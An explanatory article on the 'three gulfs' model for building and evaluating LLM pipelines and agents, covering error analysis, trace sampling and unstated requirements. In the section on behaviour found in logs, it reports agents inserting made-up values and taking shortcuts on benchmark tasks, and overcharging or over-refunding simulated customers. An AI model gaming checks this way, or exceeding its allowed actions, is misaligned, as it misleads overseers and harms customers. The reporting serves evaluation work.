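# Gaps between data, developer intent and model behaviour in building LLM agents

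## What are the three parties, and what are the gaps between them?

The "three gulfs" model is a framework for working out why software that relies on a large language model (LLM) goes wrong. It has three parties: the developer, who decides what the software should do and writes its instructions; the data, meaning both inputs and outputs; and the LLM pipeline, which turns inputs into outputs. The comprehension gap is between the developer and the data, because the developer knows only part of what the data contain. The specification gap is between the developer and the pipeline, because the instructions leave out part of what the developer wants. The generalisation gap is between the data and the pipeline, because the pipeline gets some inputs wrong even when the instructions are clear.

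Shreya Shankar, a doctoral researcher at UC Berkeley who works on data systems, published the model with colleagues in 2025. She has since taught it in a course on evaluating AI products with Hamel Husain, a machine learning engineer who previously worked at Airbnb and GitHub. According to *Hamel Husain's Blog*, over 5,000 students from more than 500 companies have enrolled, so the course has probably introduced many people who build on LLMs to the model.

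### Pipelines, agents and traces

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and returns text. The prompt usually contains the developer's instructions and the material to work on, such as an email. An LLM pipeline is one or more calls to a model plus the code around them, which fetches the email, puts it in the prompt and stores the answer. An agent is a pipeline in which the model also chooses actions. Asked to arrange a meeting, an agent might search the mailbox, open the calendar, and choose its next step based on the results, so the developer cannot know the sequence of steps beforehand. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) lists four capabilities that software for building agents typically supports: planning, memory, tool use and the execution of actions.

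A model only produces text, however, so another program, called the harness, has to run the search and pass the results back. Libraries such as LangChain give developers ready-made parts for writing an agent. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) distinguishes these libraries from the execution infrastructure that an agent runs inside, which includes the harness.

The trace is the full record of one run: the inputs, the model's outputs, the tool calls and the results of those calls. An evaluator is any check that scores an output. It can be a few lines of code, a person, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted with grading instructions.

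### The gaps in an email assistant

The usual teaching example is an assistant that processes email. In Gupta and Husain's (2025) *AI Evals*, a newsletter article for product managers and engineers, the assistant must extract the sender's name, summarise the key requests, and assign the message to a category.

Such an assistant may receive thousands of messages a day, in many formats and with varying clarity. Nobody on the team reads all of them, or all of the outputs, which also count as data. The comprehension gap is the difference between what the developer knows about this data and what it contains. In *How to think about evals*, his notes on the course's first session, Strick van Linschoten (2025) points out that developers could use statistics to summarise the data in older kinds of machine learning, but free text is much harder to handle. He thinks many prototypes never get past this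 point, because the team senses that the prototype more or less works but can't identify how it fails, and so doesn't know what to improve.

The specification gap is the distance between what the developer wants and what the instructions contain. For example, the prompt "Extract the sender's name and summarize the key requests in this email" leaves open how long the summary should be, whether it should be a paragraph or a list, whether a request counts if the writer only hints at it, and whether the sender is a display name, an address, or both. Gupta and Husain write that the model cannot infer these decisions. That seems slightly too strong, since a model will often guess the common preference, but it is still guessing. *The Annotated Guide to the Maven Evals Course*, in which the software vendor ZenML matches the course's chapters with company cases, gives a fuller example from the design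 company Canva. To get consistent summaries of its incident reports from GPT-4, Canva had to set a limit of 600 characters, require blameless language, fix the format and supply several examples.

The generalisation gap is the distance between what clear instructions require and what the pipeline does on real inputs. For example, an assistant asked to extract an email's sender might return Elon Musk when the email only mentions him in its body. That is wrong whether "sender" means a display name or an address. In machine learning, "generalisation" usually refers to the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. The term is looser here, since the developer typically hasn't trained the model. Gupta and Husain hold that this gap will never close completely, even as models improve, because no model will be accurate on every input.

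One gap can cause another. Suppose a colleague forwards a customer's complaint, and the assistant names the customer as the sender when the developer wanted the colleague. This is a specification gap, because "sender" could mean either person and the developer didn't specify which in the prompt. The developer may have left this out because they had never opened a forwarded message, in which case a comprehension gap caused the specification gap.

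The comprehension gap therefore seems to differ in kind from the other two. It keeps the developer from noticing what the prompt lacks or what the pipeline gets wrong, but it doesn't by itself cause errors in the output, such as a wrong name. Gupta and Husain's procedure fits this reading. They tell developers who inspect outputs to expect failures that point to ambiguous instructions or to inconsistent performance across inputs, and they include no separate class for failures of comprehension.

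### From Norman's gulfs to the developer's

The word "gulf" comes from the design researcher Donald Norman, who in 1988 described two gulfs between a person and a device. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines the gulf of execution as people's difficulty in figuring out how to do what they want, and the gulf of evaluation as their inability to interpret the system's output. Both occur even with simple objects such as door handles. Subramonyam and colleagues (2023) argued that Norman's scheme, when applied to LLMs, overlooks how a person gets from a goal to a clear intention and then to a prompt. They called this process envisioning, and the distance it has to cover the "gulf of envisioning".

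*Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (Shankar, Chopra and colleagues, April 2025) appears to be the first paper to state the three-party model. DocWrangler is a workspace for people who analyse large collections of documents with LLMs. For example, a user might have a model extract every complaint from a set of student course reviews, merge the complaints that mean the same thing, and summarise each group. The three parties are the user, the pipeline of LLM operations and the data. Drawing on Norman, the paper identifies one gulf between each pair.

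Norman's two gulfs, execution and evaluation, both describe the relation between a person and a device, each from one direction. Treating the data as a separate party gives three relations, one of which, between pipeline and data, involves no person. Specification roughly corresponds to Norman's execution and comprehension to his evaluation, but the fit is loose because comprehension also covers raw documents that no system produced. Generalisation has no counterpart in Norman's pair, because it requires a device that can be given a perfectly clear instruction and still carry it out correctly on one document and wrongly on the next.

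The specification gulf in this paper is also wider than the email example suggests. Shankar, Chopra and colleagues include discovering what one wants, which is often possible only after exploring enough of the data to see which questions it can answer. Under this definition, comprehension and specification overlap. The same overlap appears in ZenML's guide. It lists DocETL, the data-processing system underneath DocWrangler, as a case of the comprehension gap, then describes its users' trouble as "a fundamental specification challenge".

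It is less clear how the newer model relates to the gulf of envisioning. Shankar, Chopra and colleagues say in a footnote that, for document processing, the gulf of envisioning includes all three of their own gulfs. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* defines it more narrowly, as the distance between what users intend and the prompts they end up with, which is close to the specification gap alone. Under either definition, the three-party model draws distinctions that the single gulf does not.

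In the DocWrangler setting, one person asks the question, writes the prompts and reads the answers. A company that sells an email assistant divides those roles among different people. When Shankar and Husain began teaching the three-party model in May 2025, they replaced "user" with "developer", which changed where the people who use the product fit in. In Strick van Linschoten's notes, the data are whatever users type and what the application returns. End users therefore enter the model through the data they generate, and what they want counts only to the extent that the developer has learned and adopted it.

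Gupta and Husain, writing on 6 June 2025, wrongly attribute the three gulfs to *Who Validates the Validators?* by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024). That paper doesn't describe the gulfs or cite Norman. It presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write evaluators and compare the evaluators' grades with their own, and its main finding is that people revise their criteria while they grade. The error is understandable, because Shankar is the first author of the 2024 paper and a co-first author of the DocWrangler paper. Gupta and Husain also draw on the 2024 finding when they observe that requirements often emerge only after a developer has seen early outputs.

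Shankar and Husain have since turned the course into a book, *Evals for AI Engineers* (2026), which O'Reilly lists for October 2026 and offers online to members. The course reader, which served as the draft, introduces the model in its first chapter with the same pairs as above (developer and data, developer and pipeline, data and pipeline). The book's first chapter starts with the difficulty that makes such a model useful. Shankar and Husain write that LLM applications have neither deterministic responses nor a formal specification of what they should do, so a developer has no settled standard for calling an output a bug.

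### A different repair for each gap

It is useful to distinguish the gaps because they call for different work. Shankar, Chopra and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary analyst who has 87 transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients, and wants to know how comfortable and open the patients are during their visits. The analyst asks the model for each patient's discomfort level and tries the prompt on ten transcripts. Most of the answers are "medium" or "high", which looks odd. The analyst reads further and finds that the model has rated physical symptoms, although the question was about behaviour. Reading the outputs narrowed the comprehension gap and exposed a specification gap, which the analyst addresses by rewriting the prompt to describe behavioural signs of discomfort. With the new prompt, the model rates many transcripts "low".

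The next problem is that the same model call also has to list the patient's symptoms, and it handles the two tasks inconsistently on long transcripts. More careful wording would probably not fix this. DocWrangler proposes splitting each transcript into chunks, running the operation on each chunk and merging the results. The DocWrangler paper uses this story to illustrate the tool, and also reports a study with ten real users. The story isn't evidence that the work usually goes this smoothly, but it shows one project needing three kinds of repair in succession.

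The course teaches a similar set of gaps. In the first week, students start error analysis, in which they read traces, label the first failure in each and sort the labels into types (*This Week's Overview*). The teachers also assign a role, or "hat", to each gap, according to a student's notes, *Takeaways from Lesson 1 of the AI Evals Course* (2025).

| Gap | DocWrangler's feature | Repair in the course | Hat |
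|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Notes that users attach to documents and outputs | Read traces and sort the failures into types | Data scientist |
| Specification | LLM-assisted rewriting of the prompt, based on those notes | Put the missing preference or fact into the prompt | Product |
| Generalisation | LLM-assisted splitting of an operation into smaller ones | Use a stronger model, choose among several sampled answers, or split the task | Engineer |

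People confuse the specification gap with the generalisation gap. Strick van Linschoten says the two can feel similar, and he suspects that technically minded people take refuge in generalisation, where there are plenty of tools to play with and vendors to sell them. Husain and Shankar explained how they tell the two apart in a course chat on 27 May 2025, which Husain later put online in *Discord Channel Fetcher with Thread Support*. Husain's example of a specification error is a shop's AI assistant that cannot answer a question about opening hours because the developer forgot to supply them. If the model has the hours and still answers wrongly, he considers it more or less a generalisation problem. Shankar advises writing a preference down clearly enough for a human to understand, and counting the remaining failures as generalisation failures. She includes cases where the model follows a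 clear instruction only some of the time.

This advice puts fixing the prompt before building automated checks, largely because a prompt fix takes less effort. A developer can add a sentence to a prompt in a minute. Shankar then likes to read about 30 new traces, and if the failure does not recur, she does not prioritise building an evaluator for it. Automated checking can take much more work. Gupta and Husain say an LLM judge requires more than 100 labelled examples plus continuing maintenance, and they report that many teams build complicated evaluation systems for preferences, such as short answers, that they never put in the prompt.

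The choice of repair is more open for generalisation failures. Shankar told her students that there was no clear answer and they would have to experiment. In *AI Product Engineering Notes*, Husain suggests an order for improving products in general. He starts with retrieval and context, which is the material the pipeline fetches and gives to the model, then moves to the system and its harness. He considers further training of the model only after everything else.

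With agents, the missing piece of a specification may lie outside the prompt. ZenML describes agents whose software kit reported failed requests only as "HTTP Error 422: Unprocessable Entity", so they tried random variations. Once the kit passed on the detailed message, for instance that a contact requires a first and a last name, the agents corrected themselves immediately. ZenML calls this a textbook specification failure, and it is one by Husain's opening-hours test, because the model lacked a fact it needed. Yet the developer's instructions may have been perfectly clear, and the failure was fixed by changing what the tool returned.

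## Why can a developer not simply read what the agent does?

A developer can read any trace from start to finish, but nobody has time to read them all, and even one can be very long. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on standard tests and collected 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of model calls. That averages about 115,000 tokens per run, roughly the length of a novel. Some of it is probably repetition, since an agent typically resends the earlier conversation with each call, but it is still far more than a person could read for every run.

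The developer therefore doesn't know everything the inputs contain, or the range of things the pipeline will do with them. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* reports a user study with an example of each gap. One participant, extracting medication details from medical transcripts, found doses such as "200g" where the speaker must have meant 200mg. The model had copied the doses faithfully, and someone who had never seen such a transcript would be unlikely to write an instruction about impossible doses. Another participant found "muscle aches" in a patient's list of symptoms, although only the doctor had mentioned them, in a question. That transcript contained nothing odd, and a developer could have read every transcript in the collection without learning that the model would make this mistake.

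The two kinds of ignorance are harder to separate with an agent. After its first action, an agent's inputs include the results of its own tool calls, so an agent that opens a different web page also gets different data. The developer therefore can't collect all the inputs beforehand and study them.

### Behaviour that appeared only in the logs

Kapoor and colleagues' project is a good source on what people miss when they don't read traces. It covered nine models and nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000. For four of the benchmarks, the researchers also examined 2,184 transcripts with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search for behaviour a person describes.

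AssistantBench sets questions that require searching the web. Docent flagged eight cases in which an agent working on the benchmark came across the official answer online, for example in a copy of the benchmark on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. But in two of the three cases that the paper describes, the agent noticed the answer and carried on without using it. The shortcuts were plainer on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research by running its code. One agent ran into errors, edited the script and inserted made-up values. Another searched the code for an axis label instead of running the program and reading the label from the result.

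The most expensive mistakes were on TAU-bench Airline, where an agent handles bookings for simulated customers. One agent charged $2,010 to a customer whose budget was $1,000, and used the wrong payment method. Another refunded $200 when its instructions allowed $100. Under pass-or-fail scoring, these mistakes count the same as any other failed task.

By reading the logs, Kapoor and colleagues also found an error in the test itself. The agent program in the benchmark's official repository puts worked examples in the prompt, and some of these came from the test set. The team discarded the scores after spending about $1,000 on the runs. The wrong charges and refunds above come from the same runs, so they are evidence that agents can make such mistakes, but not of how often agents would make them in a test without leaked examples.

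Successful runs often contained failed tool calls too. On SciCode, where agents write scientific programs, every run that passed at least part of its task had one, as did 84% of successful runs on CORE-Bench. A developer who checked only the final answers would not know that tools failed this often.

These findings depend on how accurately Docent flags transcripts. For one question on each of three benchmarks, the researchers checked 31 to 49 flagged transcripts by hand, and 87% to 100% of the flags were correct. They did not measure how many cases Docent missed, which would have required reading long transcripts that had no flags. The behaviour was therefore probably at least as common as the flags indicate. The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025 or earlier, so the frequencies may not hold for current ones.

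### How many traces are enough?

A developer who cannot read every trace can read a random sample, but the sample may miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, the chance that 100 randomly chosen traces contain no example of it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 300 traces, the chance falls to about 5%. In general, a random sample of *n* traces has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of missing a failure that occurs with frequency *p*.

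| Frequency of the failure | Missed by 30 traces | Missed by 100 traces | Missed by 300 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% of runs | 21% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1% of runs | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% of runs | 97% | 90% | 74% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a developer needs to read about 3/*p* traces, where *p* is the fraction of runs in which the failure occurs. That is 300 traces for a failure in 1% of runs and 3,000 for one in 0.1%. A small sample therefore usually reveals common failures but often misses rare ones.

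The calculation assumes that the traces are independent and randomly sampled from real use, and that the reader recognises the failure on sight. These assumptions are often wrong. The latest 100 traces may all come from one busy afternoon and a handful of customers, in which case they contain less information than 100 independent ones. Readers also overlook failures, especially when the output is fluent. If a reader notices the failure only half the time, the chance of missing it in 100 traces rises from 37% to 61%. Even a reader who notices every instance will see a 1% failure only once per 100 traces on average, which is little evidence for deciding whether it is a pattern.

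In an agent that handles 5,000 requests a day, a one-in-a-thousand failure will happen about five times a day, and a developer who reads 100 random traces will probably see none of them. A clumsy summary can be fixed later, but if the agent is charging the wrong credit card, the developer needs to fix it right away, and reading 3,000 traces to find an example is a poor use of time.

Searching is the better way to find rare and severe failures. A developer could pull out every run in which the agent called the payment tool and compare the amount with what the customer had agreed to. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, discuss a coding agent that deletes a database. They point out that such events are rare enough for a person to check every hit, so the search should miss as few as possible, even if it raises some false alarms.

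A targeted search only finds failures that somebody has thought to look for. Developers also can't use it to estimate how often a failure occurs unless they know how many runs the search covered and how many failures it would have missed. Those who rely on it still need to read some traces at random to find failures they hadn't imagined.

### How people read when a tool helps them

The DocWrangler study gives some direct evidence of how people deal with more text than they can read. The tool has one main feature for each gap: user notes for comprehension, assisted prompt rewriting for specification, and assisted splitting of operations for generalisation. For the splitting feature, a model automatically checks five outputs after each run, and if it finds a problem, the user gets a notification with the reason.

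The researchers recruited ten people through the Discord server of DocETL, the system that DocWrangler runs on. Four of them had used DocETL before. Each joined a video call of about an hour, which included a 15-minute demonstration and then at least 40 minutes of work on two or more tasks while thinking aloud. Six worked on doctor-patient conversations, two on US presidential debates, and two on their own documents (safety records and privacy policies). The tasks ranged from extracting a patient's name and age to identifying the questions a debater had evaded. Participants gave the tool a median rating of 6.5 for ease of use on a seven-point scale, and nobody gave less than 5.

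The participants' behaviour is more informative than their ratings of the tool. None of the ten started by reading the documents. They all began by writing a "map" operation, an instruction that the model applies to each document separately, and learned about the documents from the results. Seven built one operation at a time and inspected its output before continuing. The other three wrote a complete pipeline before looking at any output.

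This was more careful than it sounds. One participant, a doctor, noticed that "back pain" kept appearing in the outputs, filtered for it, and went back to the original transcripts to see which other conditions the patients had. The doctor then wrote the model a note explaining how acute back pain differs from chronic back pain. The doctor also coined the phrase "prompt rubber ducking" for working out what to ask by trying things on the model. The name comes from programmers' habit of explaining a bug to a rubber duck. Other users wrote deliberately vague prompts to see what the model would pick up.

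However, someone who learns about documents through a model's outputs sees only what the model extracted. If the model misses something in every document, a reader who never opens the documents is unlikely to notice.

Six of the ten participants also turned open-ended tasks into classifications, because labels are easier to check than prose. One participant, who was studying trust between doctors and patients, first had the model write a short summary of each conversation, then added a true-or-false label for trust. The label came out "true" every time, so they replaced it with a five-point scale. The scores were still mostly high, but they varied enough for the participant to compare high and low cases and identify relevant behaviour, such as a patient stuttering. A chart of labels can reveal a problem across a whole collection but can't establish that any particular label is right, so this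 technique mainly helps people decide where to read.

Participants also used features for gaps other than the ones they were designed for. They used the notifications about overly complex tasks, which the designers had meant for the generalisation gap, to find errors they had missed. Checking a specific claim that the model had left something out was much easier than searching all the documents for omissions.

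The researchers also put DocWrangler online and recorded more than 1,500 pipeline runs over two months. They compared successive versions of a pipeline that users had created within five minutes of each other. In 53% of cases, the pipeline became more complex because the user had added operations or switched to a stronger model. In 18% it became simpler, and in 29% the user changed only the prompts or the output format. Users asked for help rewriting a prompt 150 times, and in over half of those cases they hadn't written any notes. This fits the sessions, where people worked on their instructions before they had studied the data. But the figures don't show whether the pipelines got better. The researchers produced these statistics with DocWrangler itself and checked a sample of 50 extractions and classifications by hand.

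This evidence is suggestive at best for someone building agents. The study had only ten participants, all of whom came from the tool's own community and had used LLMs before. It had no comparison group working without DocWrangler, so it can't show how much any feature narrowed its gap. The researchers also acknowledge that real document analysis often takes days or weeks. More importantly, the documents in the study stayed the same whatever the model did, unlike the data an agent works with. The models are also old, with 82% of the online pipelines using GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but it isn't clear whether this leads people to read more carefully or to stop reading.

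### Error analysis

Husain and Shankar's course teaches error analysis, a more disciplined way to read what an agent does. Its main steps come from grounded theory, a method social scientists have used since the 1960s to build categories from interviews and field notes. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) consider error analysis the most important activity in evaluation, because teams learn from it which evaluators are worth building.

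The developer starts by collecting traces. Husain and Shankar suggest about 100 diverse traces, and let a coding agent cluster the data and propose which ones to include. They describe the number as a guardrail, and it looks like a rule of thumb from practice. A team without users can generate synthetic inputs.

Next, in a step called "open coding", someone who knows the subject reads the traces and writes free-form notes on whatever seems wrong from the user's point of view. Beginners should note only the first failure in each trace, because early errors tend to cause later ones, although finding the step that mattered can be difficult. *Error analysis to find failure modes* (2025), a set of notes on the course, also recommends leaving causes aside at this stage. For the email assistant, a good note would be "named the customer as sender of a forwarded complaint" rather than "the prompt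 is ambiguous", which is a diagnosis and might be wrong.

The reader then groups similar notes into failure modes, a step called "axial coding", and counts how many traces fall into each. For example, three notes about forwarded messages and a fourth about a name taken from a quoted reply could form a single failure mode, "sender taken from quoted text". The categories should come from the notes, not from a stock list of faults such as "inaccurate" or "unhelpful". With a stock list, the reader might put these four cases in different groups and miss what they have in common.

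A developer can stop reading traces when new ones no longer reveal new failure modes or change the existing ones, a point that researchers call theoretical saturation. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) advises reading at least 100 traces and continuing for as long as there is something to learn. The criteria can also shift as a person reads, which makes it harder to tell when the list of failure modes is stable.

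Saturation is a sensible stopping rule, but it can miss rare failures. By the arithmetic above, a failure that affects 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 random traces, so a list of failures can look complete without it. Choosing diverse traces should help more when the failure occurs with unusual inputs, such as forwarded messages or a rare language, than when it occurs at random on ordinary inputs.

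The pool's diversity also skews the counts. If forwarded messages make up 2% of the mail but 15% of the pool, errors on forwarded messages will look more common than they are. The counts are good enough for setting rough priorities, but a team that needs to know how often a failure occurs in use should count again on a separate random sample.

### Letting a model read the traces

Reading 100 traces is tedious, and an agent can help, but Husain and Shankar recommend that a person read at least the first 30 alone. They warn that early suggestions from an agent can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that take product knowledge to spot. After this first reading, the agent searches the remaining traces for similar cases, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion.

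Shankar has built a tool called Error Discovery for this way of working. According to *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026), the tool updates the list of failure modes as a person annotates traces, and rechecks earlier traces whenever a new pattern emerges. It also uses active learning, which means it chooses the next traces to show the person based on the labels so far. This should turn up more examples of known failures than reading traces at random. It is less clear whether it is also better at finding failures unlike any the person has labelled, and that will depend on how the tool chooses traces.

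Models also make mistakes when they group notes. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which users keep complaining about "lag". A model might file these complaints under "performance issues", and the team would never realise that slow responses were a recurring problem. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, 2025) reports a real case from the course, in which ChatGPT's first attempt at grouping left out the category "Did not invoke tool". The course's remedy is to assign the notes to the model's categories by hand, because notes that fit none of them show that a category is missing.

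Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process with AutoTraceGT, a system described in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*. One model-based agent labels what happens at each point in a trace and attaches a short quotation as evidence. Another groups the labels from a batch of traces into categories. A third compares these categories with the running list and decides whether to add, merge, split or flag them. The process stops when two rounds in a row each add fewer new categories than a set threshold.

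The researchers compared the results with lists of failures that human experts made by reading about 500 traces from each of three benchmarks. The benchmarks were ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), GAIA (questions that require web search and reasoning) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). AutoTraceGT recovered between 73% and 91% of the human failure modes. It did less well on individual traces. Its categories covered the expert's explanation of what had gone wrong in 88% of WebShop traces and 82% of ALFWorld traces, but only 58% of GAIA traces. A language model, GPT-5, decided what counted as a match, so its errors also affect these percentages.

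AutoTraceGT also found patterns missing from the human lists. On GAIA, for instance, agents sometimes announced a change of plan and never carried it out. The experts had sorted failures by the part of the agent responsible, such as planning or action, and this failure falls between those two. Lu and colleagues give one such example from each benchmark and see these cases as evidence that fixed lists have systematic blind spots. That seems plausible, but it may not explain every mismatch. On ALFWorld, 40% of AutoTraceGT's categories had no match in the human list, and someone would have to read the traces to find out which of those describe real failures.

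## Why does an agent follow its instructions and still do the wrong thing?

An agent can follow every instruction in its prompt and still produce something the developer rejects, because the prompt leaves out an important requirement. This is the specification gap. The developer may know what they want but not have written it down, or they may not have decided yet.

Suppose a developer tells an agent to find a free half-hour this week and book a meeting. If the agent books 7 a.m., the developer will probably say at once that nobody wants meetings before nine, and adding that to the prompt solves the problem. The next week the agent finds no free slot, so it moves an internal meeting to make room for a customer. The developer may not know whether that was right, and may want to look at several similar cases before deciding. In that case, a more careful prompt wouldn't have helped, because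 the developer didn't yet know what they wanted the agent to do.

The two failures can look identical in a trace. As a rough test, the developer can try to state the missing rule without looking at more outputs. If they can do so quickly and a colleague could apply the rule, they knew it but hadn't written it down. If they hesitate or keep adding exceptions, they still have to decide what the rule should be.

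### Stating a task and checking the result

Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, distinguish two things a developer has to specify. A statement specification describes what a task should accomplish, and a solution specification describes how to verify that an output accomplishes it. In ordinary software, the first is often a requirements document and the second a set of tests.

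Stoica and colleagues give the example of sorting the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 and 9. A programmer can write a requirements document and a program that implements it, while someone with a language model can ask for the numbers in ascending order. The request is clear, so it works as a statement specification, but they point out that neither version includes a solution specification. The omission doesn't matter here because anyone can see whether six numbers are in order. With six million numbers, someone would have to write a program to check the order.

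Even that check is easy to get wrong. *The Specification Spectrum*, a blog post about code written by language models, gives a test that runs a sorting program on random lists and checks that each number in the output is no larger than the next. On its own, this test would pass a program that always returned an empty list, or one that dropped a repeated number. A full check must also confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Everyone who asks for a sorted list wants this, so the requirement was already decided even though it wasn't written down.

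Sometimes a single text both states the task and provides a way to check the answer. Anyone who asks for a solution to *x*³ − *x* = 0 can check it by putting it back into the equation. Other requests are clear but give the person no way to check the answer. Someone who asks for the longest river in the world, and doesn't already know, may well accept "Mississippi". Stoica and colleagues also consider a request for a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style, and remark that the person might not know what a good poem looks like before seeing one. In that case the requirement is undecided, because the person has no solution specification even in their own head.

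Many instructions to agents don't specify what counts as success. A developer might tell a support agent to resolve a customer's complaint without deciding whether "resolved" means that the agent issued a refund, that the customer confirmed the problem was fixed, or just that the customer stopped writing. Until the developer decides, they can't tell the agent when to stop or judge from a trace whether it stopped too early.

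### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar and colleagues' study of the evaluation tool EvalGen is the best-known evidence that developers discover what they want by looking at outputs. The researchers used Twitter to recruit nine practitioners who had built LLM pipelines, and gave each up to 40 minutes with the tool. In the supplied task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. Participants chose criteria for a good output, often from the tool's suggestions, and graded outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

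Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the paper lists the same five participants as reinterpreting criteria they already had. Two of them first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. Grading before choosing any criteria helped, but people who started that way still kept refining their criteria.

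Participants disagreed, for example, about a prompt instruction not to extract hashtags as entities. The instruction looks complete until a case such as a tweet containing "#Nike" shows that people read it differently. One participant wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, but only decided this after grading several outputs. Another was happy for the model to extract Nike without the hash sign. A third noticed that the outputs were inconsistent and began to wonder which behaviour was right.

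Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before they have judged outputs. They also doubt that more time would solve this, because their participants were adapting their criteria to one model's outputs, and a different model or prompt would produce something else. They compare this to how courts keep refining their standards as new cases arrive, and how teachers often revise a marking scheme partway through grading.

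The study is good evidence that drift happens, even among experienced people and within an hour, but it is too small to show how common drift is. Even in a random sample, five people out of nine would be compatible with a true share from about 21% to 86%, and these nine volunteered because the subject interested them. Six of them also kept a prompt someone else had written, so some of the drift may have come from getting to know an unfamiliar task. A developer who has run an email product for two years might start with firmer criteria. The sessions were too short to show whether criteria eventually settle, so the claim that they never do is based on the argument about changing outputs.

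Taken literally, the conclusion is also too strong. A developer can write a complete check for sorting, a refund limit or a required file format before seeing any output. The claim is much more convincing for tasks where quality is a matter of judgement and the inputs vary more than anyone can foresee. For those tasks, a developer should expect the first specification to be incomplete and leave time to revise it after reading outputs. This narrower conclusion has support beyond the nine people. Participants in the DocWrangler study also worked out what to ask by looking at what the model returned, and people can't have a considered preference about a kind of input they have never imagined.

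### What happens to an unwritten requirement

When a prompt lacks a requirement, the model's output depends on its default behaviour, which comes largely from training. The default is often fine. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often, using three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions.

For each task, the researchers compiled 20 plausible requirements. A travel adviser, for instance, should mention visa rules. They took some requirements from prompts that people already use and had a language model propose others by brainstorming or by analysing faulty outputs. Each test prompt contained ten of the 20, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. The researchers checked every output against all 20, using either a script or an LLM judge. A human reviewer checked a sample of 1,095 of the judge's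 decisions and agreed with 95.6% of them.

Leaving out a requirement reduced the share of outputs from GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B that satisfied it by an average of about 23 percentage points. In the worst case the share fell by 93 points, but in 41.1% of cases outputs still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The models were much better at meeting some kinds of unstated requirement than others.

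| Kind of unstated requirement | Cases where at least 98% of outputs met it |
|---|---|
| Concerns format | 70.7% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| Concerns style | 32.0% |
| Applies only to some inputs | 22.9% |
| Found by analysing faulty outputs | 21.5% |

Developers seem to write many instructions for things the model would have done anyway. The low figure for requirements found in faulty outputs suggests that error analysis identifies requirements worth writing down. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because those requirements came from outputs where other models had already made mistakes.

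Requirements that apply only to some inputs cause the most trouble, because models and developers often miss them. Yang and colleagues calculate that if a requirement is relevant to 20% of inputs and the model violates it in half of those cases, a developer has to read 29 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing a violation. The developer has to read more if the violation is easy to overlook, such as a missing warning about the weather.

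The defaults also depended on the rest of the prompt. For a given unstated requirement, the share of outputs that met it varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice that for stated requirements. The difference grew when the researchers excluded requirements that interfered with one another. Editing one line of a prompt can therefore change the agent's behaviour on a subject the prompt never mentions.

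### When a new model has different defaults

A new version of a model is trained differently, so its defaults may differ. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o, and separately three generations of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Most updates made little difference or improved the results, but in 22.9% of cases the outputs met a requirement less often than before. For unstated requirements, the rate fell by more than 20 percentage points in 5.9% of cases, almost double the share for stated ones.

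Some of the drops came from seemingly minor updates. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this, and 14% less likely to mention customer support. A developer whose product descriptions had always been easy to skim might never have thought to require this. They would have had no check for it, and nothing in their prompt would explain the change.

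Yang and colleagues suggest that newer models follow instructions better, which helps with stated requirements but doesn't preserve older models' default behaviour. Writing a requirement down therefore reduces, but doesn't remove, the risk from an update.

The exact figures are probably out of date, since all these models are from 2024 or early 2025. The prompts were also artificial, and the researchers didn't observe developers at work. They found the same pattern in two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, where models met even fewer unstated requirements. Stronger models may well supply more of what a prompt lacks, but their defaults may still change from one version to the next, and a change that pleases most users can break a particular product.

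The main experiments scored single responses. In an agent, a changed default could affect both how its answers read and what it does, such as whether it asks before spending money or how many times it retries a failed search.

### What users of coding agents object to

Yang and colleagues chose which requirements to test. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the failures people run into in practice. It analyses 20,574 sessions with coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, drawn from 1,639 public code repositories and dating from September 2024 to April 2026. The paper calls the people in these sessions "developers" because they write software, but they are the agent's users.

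The researchers looked for two kinds of misalignment. Instruction misalignment means the agent didn't correctly do what the user explicitly asked. Intention misalignment means it didn't correctly infer what the user meant beyond the literal request. An episode could involve both, and the researchers counted it only if the user visibly corrected the agent or objected.

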